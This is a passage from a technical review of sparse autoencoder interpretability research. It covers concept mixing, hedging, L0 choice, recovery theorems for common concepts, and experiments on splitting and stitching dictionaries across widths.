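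No penalty of this kind removes a child from its parent's unit, because the child never occurs alone and responding to it doesn't make the unit active on any additional input. Chanin and colleagues also calculated the loss for a single unit when the child is present in a quarter of the parent's occurrences and when it is present in three quarters. In both cases the best direction was a mixture of parent and child, and a penalty of 0.1 did not change it. The eigenvector calculation gives the child 0.30 and 0.85 times the parent's weight, so a child that usually accompanies its parent makes up almost half of the unit.

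Negative shares also remain despite the penalty, because a negative component in the encoder never makes the unit more active. They may be very common, since most pairs of specific topics rarely occur together. In a later paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a unit for French poetry that contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter". Such a component has no sensible interpretation, and a label based on the unit's most activating passages would not mention it.

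### Adding units to a language model's dictionary

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers can't measure the shares directly. But the decoder formula implies that if a new unit takes over a previously omitted concept, that concept's direction should disappear from the older units. Researchers can check this because the change in the older units should lie along the new unit's direction.

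Chanin and colleagues built a measure on this idea. They trained a dictionary of $m$ units on 250 million tokens and made a copy with 64 additional units. They then trained both versions on another 250 million tokens, so that only the additional units distinguished them. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the direction of unit $i$ in the extended dictionary and its direction in the original one, with both directions scaled to length 1. The hedging degree is

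$$h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\big\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\big\| - \big\|P_{\text{random}}\,\delta_i\big\|\Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the change that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new directions, and $P_{\text{random}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. A value of zero means that the older units moved no more towards or away from the new ones than towards or away from random directions.

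They calculated the hedging degree for dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 units, mostly on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with Llama-3.2-1B as a check. It was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below and fell as width increased, but never reached zero. Width affected it much more than the layer or the L0 did. Dictionaries that kept a fixed number of active units had a higher average hedging degree than those with a penalty on the sum of activations, perhaps because the penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated concepts.

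The researchers looked at decoder directions because absorption changes a parent's encoder but not its decoder. This rules out absorption as an explanation, but the random baseline is weak. Activations in a language model vary much more in some directions than in others, and learned units concentrate in the high-variance directions. Any small change to a learned unit may therefore overlap more with other learned units than with random directions, even without mixing. Comparing the changes with 64 units from a separately trained dictionary would be a stricter test.

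The decline with width is also hard to interpret. Adding 64 units to a dictionary of 128 increases its size by half, while adding them to one of 65,536 increases it by a tenth of a percent. In the second case the new units can remove only a small part of what is mixed into the older ones, so a lot of mixing can remain even when the hedging degree is low. The formula does predict that each missing concept has a smaller share in the units of wide dictionaries, where the concepts still missing are rarer, but the hedging degree does not measure the total share of omitted concepts in a unit.

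In one example of such a change, Chanin and colleagues added a single unit to a dictionary of 8,192 units and continued training. The new unit was active on the parts of web pages that load CSS files, which set a page's appearance. The older unit that lost the largest component along the new unit's direction was active on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking to CSS files but also for other kinds of link. This older unit had apparently contained part of the narrower concept until that concept got its own unit, as a parent's unit does in the experiments with two concepts. The example is informative because the researchers selected the older unit by a fixed rule, but it is only one case.

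*HiPACE* (2026) reports very little hedging in the units of another small model, Pythia-160m, but its low scores are not evidence against the kind of mixing that Chanin and colleagues describe. For each of 50 families of related words, it takes the unit most often active on those words and scores hedging as 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine between the unit's encoder and decoder directions. The median score was 0.014. The mixing that Chanin and colleagues describe is roughly the same in both directions, so it would add little to this score. In the eigenvector calculation the two directions are identical, so a unit with a 0.236 share of the child would score exactly zero.

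### Too few active units

A concept can have a unit and still be missing from the reconstruction of a particular input. If an input contains eleven concepts but only five units can be active, six concepts are omitted. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* that these omissions cause the same kind of mixing even when the dictionary has a unit for every concept.

One experiment trained dictionaries of exactly 50 units on artificial activations built from 50 concepts. The concepts had perpendicular directions and random correlations, and an average of 11 were present at a time. With an L0 of 11, the units matched the concepts. With an L0 of 5, every unit was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, many units were still correct, but others were mixtures.

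Dictionaries are usually compared by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but this standard can favour an incorrect dictionary over the correct one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the 50 true directions as the dictionary and allowed only 5 active units, the mean squared error was 4.88. The trained dictionary had an error of only 2.73 at the same L0, even though every unit in it was wrong.

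A short argument shows why training moves away from the correct directions. Start with every unit pointing exactly along its concept. On some inputs, unit $i$ is active with strength $m_i$, concept $j$ is present with strength $m_j$, and the limit on active units excludes unit $j$. The reconstruction then misses concept $j$ entirely, at a cost of $m_j^2$. Now tilt unit $i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ towards concept $j$. The squared error on these inputs becomes

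$$\frac{(m_j - \epsilon\, m_i)^2}{1+\epsilon^2} \;\approx\; m_j^2 - 2\,\epsilon\, m_i m_j .$$

On all other inputs, the tilt increases the error by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\epsilon$ is small. A slight tilt therefore lowers the average error, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this in an experiment with five concepts, of which two were present on average. They started training at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and the units still became mixtures.

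The proof requires only that the two concepts sometimes occur together, but in the five-concept experiments the mixing had the same sign as the correlation, and uncorrelated concepts did not mix. The difference probably arises because the proof assumes a dictionary without a bias. A bias can absorb the average strength of a missing concept, as an intercept does in a regression, and leave only the correlated part for the units.

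Raising the L0 later does not fully correct the units. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct value of 11, many units stayed wrong. When they started at 20 and lowered it to 11, the units were correct.

The right L0 does not make up for missing units either. With 25 units for the same 50 concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected the best L0 to be 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent concepts present at once. Units mixed concepts least near that value, but they still contained parts of the other 25 concepts.

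For language models, the researchers used an indirect sign of mixing. If many units contain a share of the same concept, their directions become more similar, so the average absolute cosine between pairs of units rises. In dictionaries of 32,768 units for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. The dictionaries were also best at detecting known concepts from a few units at around that L0. Most of the openly available dictionaries that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100. Google recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for one of its Gemma 3 sets, although the best value for that model may differ.

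The cosine measure is better at detecting an L0 that is far too low than at finding the right one. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values. Choosing the width is also complicated because mixing has two causes. A wider dictionary has units for more concepts, but those units can still be mixtures if its L0 stays low.

### A benchmark with known concepts

Experiments with two or fifty concepts do not show how much mixing matters at a realistic scale. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. A few concepts are common and most are rare, about two thirds belong to hierarchies of parents and children, and weak random correlations connect the rest. On average, 34 concepts are present at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries of only 4,096 units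 on these data, to reproduce the shortage of units they expect with language models.

Each unit was scored as a detector of the concept whose direction it matched best. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the concept is present when the unit is active) and recall (how often the unit is active when the concept is present). The best of five designs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes, classifiers trained with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts. The activations therefore contained the information in a form that a linear classifier could use, but the dictionaries recovered it less well.

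Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the gap to mixing, but the gap has several other causes. The probes had labels, and the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, whereas a unit counted as active whenever its activation was above zero. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the concepts also interfere with one another, and the hierarchies cause absorption. Changing the L0 trades precision against recall.

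When the researchers made the random correlations stronger, most of the dictionaries reconstructed the activations better and detected concepts slightly worse, as measured by F1. Mixing would produce both changes, but the researchers think that interference and hierarchy probably have larger effects than these correlations. Parent and child concepts are also strongly correlated, so mixing may cause some of the effect of hierarchy.

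The comparison between 0.88 and 0.974 uses a single width, so it cannot show how much of the gap would disappear with 16,384 units. Korznikov and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of it would remain, since most of their dictionaries failed to recover the true directions even when they had as many units as there were concepts.

### Whether training reaches the predicted mixture

The eigenvector calculation describes the dictionary with the lowest loss, but training may end at a different one. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 dictionaries on artificial data with nested concepts, under ten combinations of nesting, sparsity penalty and dictionary size. None recovered all the concepts, and none merged concepts as the theory of the minimum predicts. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but about ten times too many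 units were active. A typical unit had a cosine of 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true direction, below the 0.95 required for recovery.

This makes it harder to predict what a unit contains, but it doesn't make the units more trustworthy. A unit with a 0.236 share of a child still has a cosine of 0.97 with the parent, so the units that Plascencia found were further from the true concepts than this mixture is. The general decoder formula requires only that the decoder be optimal for the unit activations that training produced. It would still describe those units as weighted sums of concepts, but the weights would depend on what the encoder had learned, so they couldn't be calculated from the correlations between concepts alone.

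Some evidence suggests that dictionaries for real models end up near at least a local optimum. Dorrell derived conditions that the units of any such optimum must satisfy, and found that real dictionaries met them on their training data but increasingly failed on more distant data. These conditions do not measure how large the shares of omitted concepts are. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the units in dictionaries of 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, so any mixing left most of those units recognisable when more concepts got units of their own.

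## The view that small dictionaries keep common concepts and drop rare ones

Peng and colleagues interpret the persistence of units across dictionary widths as evidence that a small dictionary represents the concepts most common in its training text and leaves out the rest. On this view, a larger dictionary keeps those concepts and adds rarer ones. An explanation built on a small dictionary would then be incomplete, but most of the dictionary's units would represent what they appear to represent.

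### Why common concepts come first

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives the simplest version of this idea. Suppose all concept directions are perpendicular, each concept is either absent or present with strength 1, and each unit responds to only one concept. Whenever a concept is present, it adds 1 to the training loss if it has no unit, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. If concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, giving it a unit lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. The best dictionary of $m$ units therefore covers the $m$ most common concepts.

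This fits the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the chance that a concept had a unit depended on how often its name occurred. Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake units in their two larger dictionaries but nothing related in the corresponding region of the smallest.

But the model assumes that each unit responds to only one concept, which rules out mixing. Peng and colleagues derive a similar result without this assumption.

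### When the list of concepts is unique

They begin with a postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation is exactly a weighted sum of concept directions, with $M$ concepts in total and at most $K$ present at a time. The strengths are never negative, and no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out. Formally, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

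$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\|$$

for every list of weights $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, where the columns of $A$ are the concept directions. If two different sets of $K$ strengths gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most $2K$ directions that cancelled exactly. The condition rules this out, so the activation determines which concepts are present and how strongly.

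The uniqueness theorem compares the true list of concepts with any other dictionary that satisfies the same conditions and reproduces every activation exactly. It assumes that every set of $K$ concepts occurs together in some inputs, with sufficiently varied strengths. The other dictionary then needs at least $K$ active units on some inputs. If it has $M$ units and never needs more than $K$ active at once, it is the true list in a different order. If it has fewer than $M$ units, some input requires at least $2K$ active units.

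Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. The person could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so the new word saves nothing once trees and sidewalks also occur separately.

The theorem doesn't show that language models have such a list. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could doubt the postulate because the conclusion is so strong. The assumption about combinations is also too strong for real concepts, since no text is about a golden retriever without being about a dog.

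### The recovery principle

A dictionary with fewer units than concepts generally can't reproduce every activation exactly, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to it. For this case Peng and colleagues proved a second theorem, the recovery principle. Number the concepts from most to least common, and let

$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

be the total frequency of the concepts beyond the first $m$. This is the average number of such concepts per input. For any desired accuracy $\eta$ below 1, there is a constant $C$ such that a dictionary of width $m$ recovers every concept with

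$$p_i \ge C\,T(m) .$$

A dictionary recovers a concept when one of its units has a direction whose cosine similarity with the concept's direction is above $\eta$, and the same unit, with a suitable threshold, detects the concept with an F1 score above $\eta$. The constant $\eta$ does not depend on the number of units or concepts.

The proof has three main steps:

1. A dictionary containing exactly the $m$ most common concepts would have an average squared error of at most $K\,T(m)$. The theorem assumes that training comes within a constant factor of the smallest possible error. The trained dictionary's error is therefore small compared with the frequency of any concept well above the tail.
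2. The dictionary must then reconstruct most inputs containing such a concept accurately. Consider all inputs with the same $K$ concepts. In principle, the dictionary could use different units for different inputs among them. But no combination of $2K$ unit directions nearly cancels, so similar activations need similar unit activations. Within some small region, a single set of $K$ units must do all the work, and these units span almost the same space as the $K$ concepts.
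3. Suppose one set of concepts is weapons, French and history, and another is weapons, fiction and email. They have only weapons in common. The proof shows that the matching sets of units also have only one unit in common, which must point along the weapons direction.

The last step would fail if two concepts always occurred together. The theorem therefore assumes that, for any two concepts, each is absent from at least a fixed fraction of the cases where the other is present. Correlated concepts can meet this condition. In the refusal example, 60% of the requests that mention a weapon have no harmful intent.

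The other assumptions are that each input contains exactly $K$ concepts, that their strengths vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and that the dictionary allows at most $K$ active units. A separate theorem covers parent and child concepts, which violate the assumption that any two concepts sometimes occur apart.

### How many concepts the guarantee covers

The recovery principle agrees with the omitted-variable formula for very common concepts, because rare concepts are absent from most of a common concept's occurrences and so can't contaminate it much. Suppose a dictionary omits exactly the concepts beyond the first $m$, and concept $i$ is present in at most half of the inputs. An omitted concept $j$ can be present in at most a fraction $p_j/p_i$ of the inputs that contain $i$. If strengths are 0 or 1 and the included concepts are uncorrelated, the allocation coefficient of $j$ in unit $i$ is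 no larger than this fraction. The shares of all the omitted concepts in unit $i$ therefore add up to at most $T(m)/p_i$, which the theorem's condition keeps below $1/C$.

The protection is weaker near the cutoff. In the refusal example, weapons appear in 10% of requests and harmful intent in 8.5%. If intent is the concept that would get the next unit, the bound on its share is 0.85. Both the 0.35 from the decoder formula and the 0.82 from joint training are below that bound.

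The number of concepts well above the tail depends on how quickly frequencies fall. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, and a dictionary has 4,096 units. The tail is then about 2.4% of the tenth concept's frequency and equal to the 64th concept's frequency. Even with $C = 1$, the theorem would cover only 64 of the 4,096 units. With 131,072 units, it would cover about 362.

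If the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $1/i$, as is roughly true of words, the theorem may not cover any concepts. With ten times as many concepts as units, the total frequency of the tail is 2.3 times that of the most common concept.

The proof's formulas also give a very large constant $C$, more than $10^{180}$ for $K = 8$, so no dictionary that leaves out a measurable amount would satisfy the condition. Peng and colleagues say their bound is loose and report much better recovery in simulations. The theorem shows that a dictionary keeps common concepts once the tail is small enough, but experiments are needed to find out how small that is.

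The simulations used up to 4,096 concepts in 512 dimensions, with eight present at a time. In one version, the concepts had no special tendency to occur together. When concept frequency fell moderately steeply from common to rare, about 94 to 96% of the units in smaller dictionaries had a unit with a matching activation pattern in every larger dictionary. The mixing view also predicts fairly clean units here, since there is little correlation to cause mixing.

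The version with parents and children is a better test. Activation patterns persisted at similar rates, from 92 to 99%, but only 61.5% of directions persisted at width 128, compared with 91.8% at width 2,048. Mixing would produce this pattern, because a parent's unit can be active on the right inputs while its direction contains parts of its missing children's directions.

Training may also fail to get close enough to the smallest possible error. Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries with enough units for every concept, so the tail was empty and the smallest possible error was zero. Training still left a large error and found mostly common concepts. However, their artificial data may barely satisfy the postulate, because 100 dimensions leave little room to separate 3,200 concepts when 20 are present at a time.

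### Persistence across widths and training data

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers for tasks such as search. They embedded about 90 million texts from 13 datasets and trained dictionaries at nine widths from 512 to 131,072, raising the L0 from 32 to 128 as the width increased.

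A unit counted as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary. A match required a cosine of at least 0.7 between the two units' directions, and each unit could have only one partner per comparison. The researchers repeated some comparisons after retraining the smaller dictionaries with an L0 of 128, and some with different random seeds.

| Width (original L0) | Gemini, persistent | Nemotron, persistent | Gemini at L0 128 | Nemotron at L0 128 | Gemini, matched in a same-width dictionary with a new seed |
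|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 59% | 51% | 43% | 41% | 92% |
| 4,096 (32) | 73% | 69% | 59% | 64% | 87% |
| 32,768 (64) | 48% | 39% | 39% | 42% | 54% |

These matches can't be accidents, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. The results also count against the idea that a wider dictionary replaces every broad unit with narrower ones. Persistent units tended to be active more often than non-persistent ones, as the theory predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, this was true in about 80 to 92% of random pairings of a persistent unit with a non-persistent one.

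The smallest dictionaries fit this view less well. A smaller percentage of units persisted at width 512 than at width 4,096, even though the 512-unit dictionary should contain the most common concepts. Random variation in training can't explain this, because 92% of that dictionary's Gemini units had a match when the researchers retrained it at the same width. Mixing is a plausible explanation, since the narrowest dictionaries omit the largest number of common concepts. At width 32,768, much of the apparent loss may be random variation, as retraining at the same width reproduced only 54% of the units.

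The researchers then compared dictionaries of 16,384 units trained on different datasets, such as ones with and without Wikipedia material. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had matches. As a baseline, they used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most. At most 15% of these matched across datasets, with a median of 1%. Units that were common in both datasets were the most likely to match.

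This agreement suggests that the dictionaries capture something in the model that doesn't depend on one body of text. But principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because small changes in the data can rotate them when several directions have similar variance.

Related evidence comes from language models. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. They ranked units by energy, the average squared activation, which depends on both frequency and strength. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the highest-energy units, which together made up half of the total energy, accounted for only 16 to 29% of the disagreement between dictionaries. The lowest-energy units, which made up a tenth of the total, accounted for 28 to 40%. The high-energy units were therefore more reproducible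 relative to their energy, although the study did not check whether they were free of mixing.

### What a match can hide

A cosine of 0.7 shows that two directions have a lot in common, but up to 51% of a unit's squared length can still lie outside the direction it matches, since the square of 0.7 is 0.49. The weapons unit with a 0.82 share of intent has a cosine of 0.77 with the pure weapons direction, so the threshold would accept it even though it contains almost as much intent as weapons.

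Two dictionaries can also match because both contain the same mixture. A persistent unit may not represent the same concept at every width, because Peng and colleagues matched each unit separately with each larger dictionary. Two directions that both have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other, so a broad unit could match one narrower unit at width 8,192 and a different one at width 16,384.

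A unit is defined by its activation pattern as well as its direction. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two units can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and perfectly proportional activations. Peng and colleagues therefore also compared activation patterns, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. At width 4,096, 60% of the Gemini units and 66% of the Nemotron units persisted by this measure. These figures support the theory, but a correlation of 0.7 leaves 51% of the variance in one unit's activation unexplained by the other's.

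The persistence results therefore show that many units in small dictionaries have recognisable counterparts in larger ones, which is a weaker claim than the recovery principle. Under that principle, recovery can reach any chosen accuracy, so evidence for it would have to show cosines approaching 1 for the most common concepts.

### Molecules

Peng and colleagues accept that small dictionaries contain mixtures. They call the true concepts "atoms" and units that combine several of them "molecules", and they expect molecules to separate into atoms as the dictionary grows.

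Their simplest example has a parent, "pet", and two children, "cat" and "dog", which are equally common. With one unit available, the best direction is proportional to

$$2\,a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}} + a_{\text{dog}} .$$

With one unit, the reconstruction of an input about a cat contains "pet" at full strength and "cat" and "dog" at half strength each. With two units, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no unit is active for pets in general. With three units, each concept can have its own unit.

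The same sequence appears in the Gemini dictionaries for words that begin with "a". Peng and colleagues used units from the widest dictionary as stand-ins for the true concepts and fitted the directions of narrower dictionaries as weighted sums of them. At width 512, the best unit for the letter "a" was

$$0.91\,a_{\text{a}} + 0.11\,a_{\text{as}} + 0.08\,a_{\text{ab}} + 0.03\,a_{\text{ap}} + 0.02\,a_{\text{ah}} ,$$

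plus smaller, negative and other terms that they left out of the display. The unit was active on 88 to 100% of the test words in each of the four two-letter groups.

This mixture is mild and consists mostly of the parent, but the children's shares fit the decoder formula. Under that formula, a child's share should grow with the fraction of the parent's occurrences that include the child. The four shares have the same order as the numbers of test words in the groups (456 for "as", 339 for "ab", 292 for "ap" and 70 for "ah"). This comparison is only suggestive, because the dictionary was trained on ordinary questions and passages, where these prefixes may have different frequencies.

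At width 2,048, the general unit was still active on all the "ah" words but on only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words. Separate units covered many of the remaining words. The "ab" unit, for example, was 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the parent direction. At width 131,072, a general unit was again active on at least 93% of the words in every group, alongside units for the individual prefixes.

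A common parent concept can therefore lose its unit while its rarer children have theirs, so the rule that small dictionaries keep common concepts and drop rare ones does not hold at every width. If a model's behaviour depended on the letter "a", an explanation built on a dictionary of width 2,048 would split the attribution among several two-letter prefixes.

Peng and colleagues looked for the same recovery in three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and biological species. For each category, they chose the single unit that detected it best on one half of the data and measured its F1 on the other half. At every level, average F1 peaked at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. For geography, they had to embed questions such as which continent a city is in, because no dictionary reliably detected the continent from the city name alone.

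The dictionaries in these comparisons differed in L0 as well as width. When the researchers gave the smaller ones an L0 of 128 too, the general "a" unit no longer disappeared temporarily. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from an L0 that is too low.

Another unit combined concepts that few people would group together. In the Gemini dictionary of width 4,096, it was active on mentions of "transform" and on a question about Autobots and Decepticons, characters from the Transformers franchise. The fitted mixture had 17 terms, including "transform" with a weight of 0.68, the franchise with 0.20, "change" with 0.17 and electrical transformers with 0.16. The label "transform" would describe only the largest part of this unit.

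Even a dictionary that recovers a parent and its children need not give a unique answer about credit. The theorem for hierarchies guarantees only that the units are active on the right inputs. Because a child never occurs without its parent, the same activation can be written in many ways:

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

for any $\lambda \ge 0$, where $p$ is the parent and $c$ the child. Suppose both strengths are 1 and a small step along the parent's direction raises the output score at a rate of 2, compared with 1 for the child's direction. With $\lambda = 0$, the gradient method credits the parent with 2 and the child with 1. With $\lambda = 1$, it credits them with 4 and −1. The units are active on exactly the same inputs in both cases, yet the child seems to promote the behaviour in one and suppress it in the other.

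### L0, strength and the missing list of true concepts

The theory requires the L0 to equal the number of concepts present, which nobody knows for a real model. Peng and colleagues found some flexibility in their simulations, but other experiments suggest that the choice of L0 can matter greatly. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a test with 128 known concepts and 8,192 units, in which half of the inputs contained three concepts and half contained 20. The dictionary recovered 98.4% of the concepts with 20 active units, but 24.2% with 30. There may be no single correct L0, since Shi and colleagues cite work in which the unit directions and the unit activations were most accurate at different values.

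Whether a concept gets a unit depends on its strength as well as its frequency. Training minimises squared error, so leaving out a rare but strong concept can add more error than leaving out a common but faint one. The recovery principle avoids this problem by assuming that all concepts have similar distributions of strength.

Some concepts may also use up many units. A model might represent the day of the year as a position on a circle, and a dictionary can keep lowering its error by assigning more units to different parts of the circle. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, one common concept of this kind took most of the units, and a dictionary of 100 million units found only 3 million concepts. They did not establish whether this happens in real models. When the simulated concepts also varied in strength, extra units soon stopped lowering the error, which would leave more units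 for rarer concepts.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that the true concepts of the two embedding models are unknown. The molecular analysis treats the units at width 131,072 as those concepts, and each unit counts as a single "atom" by construction. If any of these units mixes concepts, that mixture becomes part of the standard for judging smaller dictionaries.

Agreement between different models is a partial check. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the paper, predicted this agreement. At width 131,072, about 11,000 units in the Gemini dictionary had activation patterns that correlated at 0.7 or more with those of Nemotron units. About 27,000 units had matches at a threshold of 0.5, including units for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities. The matched units are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, but even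 at the lower threshold they make up only about a fifth of the dictionary. The others may represent concepts that only one model has, or they may be mixtures.

Peng and colleagues propose testing the theory next on the internal activations of language models. The embedding models they tested summarise a text in a single vector and do not write answers or refuse requests, so the tests could not show whether a persistent unit is credited correctly for a model's behaviour.

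## The view that there is no single correct list of concepts

Saying that a dictionary omits a concept assumes that the model has a definite list of concepts to compare the dictionary against. Some researchers doubt that such a list exists, or that a sparse autoencoder could reveal it. If the number of concepts depends on how finely someone divides them, then the number of units missing from a dictionary isn't fixed, and neither is the set of omitted variables that the omitted-variable formula requires.

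Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiments behind this doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a list of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. Their results suggest that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the units of large ones are often not atomic, so that no dictionary size gives a canonical list.

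### One unit becomes several

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found a unit for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Leask and colleagues recount that in a larger dictionary this unit split into three, one active on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ASCII text. One could say that the smaller dictionary lacks three concepts or that the larger one lacks the general concept of base64, and we can't tell from the split alone which is right.

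Splitting also makes it hard to tell whether a larger dictionary still contains a unit from a smaller one. Suvorikova and colleagues modelled a clean split, in which several units with the same direction divide a broad unit's inputs among themselves. They measured how similarly units activate on a scale from 0, for units that are never active together, to 1, for units with proportional activations. Each narrow unit's similarity to the broad one is the square root of its share of the broad unit's energy. If three units have equal shares, each similarity is 0.58, so a researcher who required 0.7 for a match would conclude that the broad unit had disappeared, even though the three narrow ones together reproduce it exactly.

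Some splits do little harm. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one of Google's dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B that has one unit for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Both units are easy to identify, and whether one unit or two would be more useful depends on the task.

### Swapping units between dictionaries

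A larger dictionary might contain new information or only divide the same information more finely. To tell which, Leask and colleagues added units from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. If the error falls, the added unit contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the unit probably repeats information already in the reconstruction.

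They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 units, and two for Gemma-2-2B. Testing every combination of units would have taken too long, so they sorted the larger dictionary's units by their cosine with the nearest unit in the smaller one. For GPT-2, they called a unit novel if this cosine was 0.7 or less. The rest, which they call reconstruction units, are largely redundant. An earlier account of the work, by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for the two smallest dictionaries:

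| Units in the dictionary of 1,536 | Number | Lowered the error when added to the dictionary of 768 | Raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Redundant | 879 | 281 | 598 |

In this pair, 43% of the larger dictionary's units were novel, while Bussmann and Leask put the general figure at about 35%. Adding all 657 novel units lowered the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterpart, a unit for words such as "suggest" and "report", had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to it. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs with "make sure" than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

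The redundant units could replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. The researchers moved in steps from 768 units to 12,288 by adding the novel units and then swapping in the redundant ones. On average, the swaps reduced both the error and the number of active units, which suggests that much of a larger dictionary's extra width is used to describe the same information with fewer units at a time.

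Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that the threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, and about a third of the units above it also lowered the error. A unit that was an equal mix of three perpendicular directions from the smaller dictionary would have a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel without containing anything new. But adding such a unit should usually raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 units did.

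The novel units are evidence that a small dictionary can omit something a larger one has, whether or not a complete list exists. The case against a single list rests on the redundant units, especially those that each resemble several units of the smaller dictionary.

### Units that break down further

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six units, one for each colour and each shape, can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine units, one for each combination, can describe it with one, "blue square". Both reconstruct the input equally well. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and every direction has length 1, the activations add up to 2 with six units and 1.41 with nine. A penalty on the sum of activations, or on the number of active units, therefore favours the nine combinations even if the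 model handles colour and shape separately.

The combinations work this well because each colour always occurs at the same strength as each shape. If the strengths varied independently, no single direction could reproduce every blue square. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues assumes such variation, which rules out the nine-unit solution, so the example does not contradict the theorem. But a real model may have many concepts whose strengths vary together.

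Leask and colleagues tested whether real units are combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the unit directions of the first. The first was a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 units, and the second described each unit's direction as a sum of entries, called meta-latents, from a list of 2,304. Each unit used four entries on average. The unit for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital "E". The unit for the Android operating system included entries for mobile phones and operating systems, but also Californian cities.

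The decomposition accounted for 55% of the variance in the unit directions. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the entries for a unit and asked it to choose that unit's description from five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 units, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers described random units, so recognising the general topic was often enough. The entries resembled the units of an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 units trained on GPT-2's activations.

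These results show that a large dictionary's units often contain the directions of broader concepts, as expected from splitting. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that when "punctuation mark" splits, its direction becomes part of the units for commas, full stops and question marks. But the 45% of the variance that the decomposition leaves out may include a direction that represents only Einstein. The model could then have separate concepts for "scientist" and "Einstein", which the dictionary would have combined. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several widths and use whichever suits the task.

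### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general unit remains and still appears to match its label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied absorption with a spelling task in which Gemma-2-2B gave the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and found the dictionary unit that best matched the probe. They could then look for words where the probe recognised the letter but the unit was inactive.

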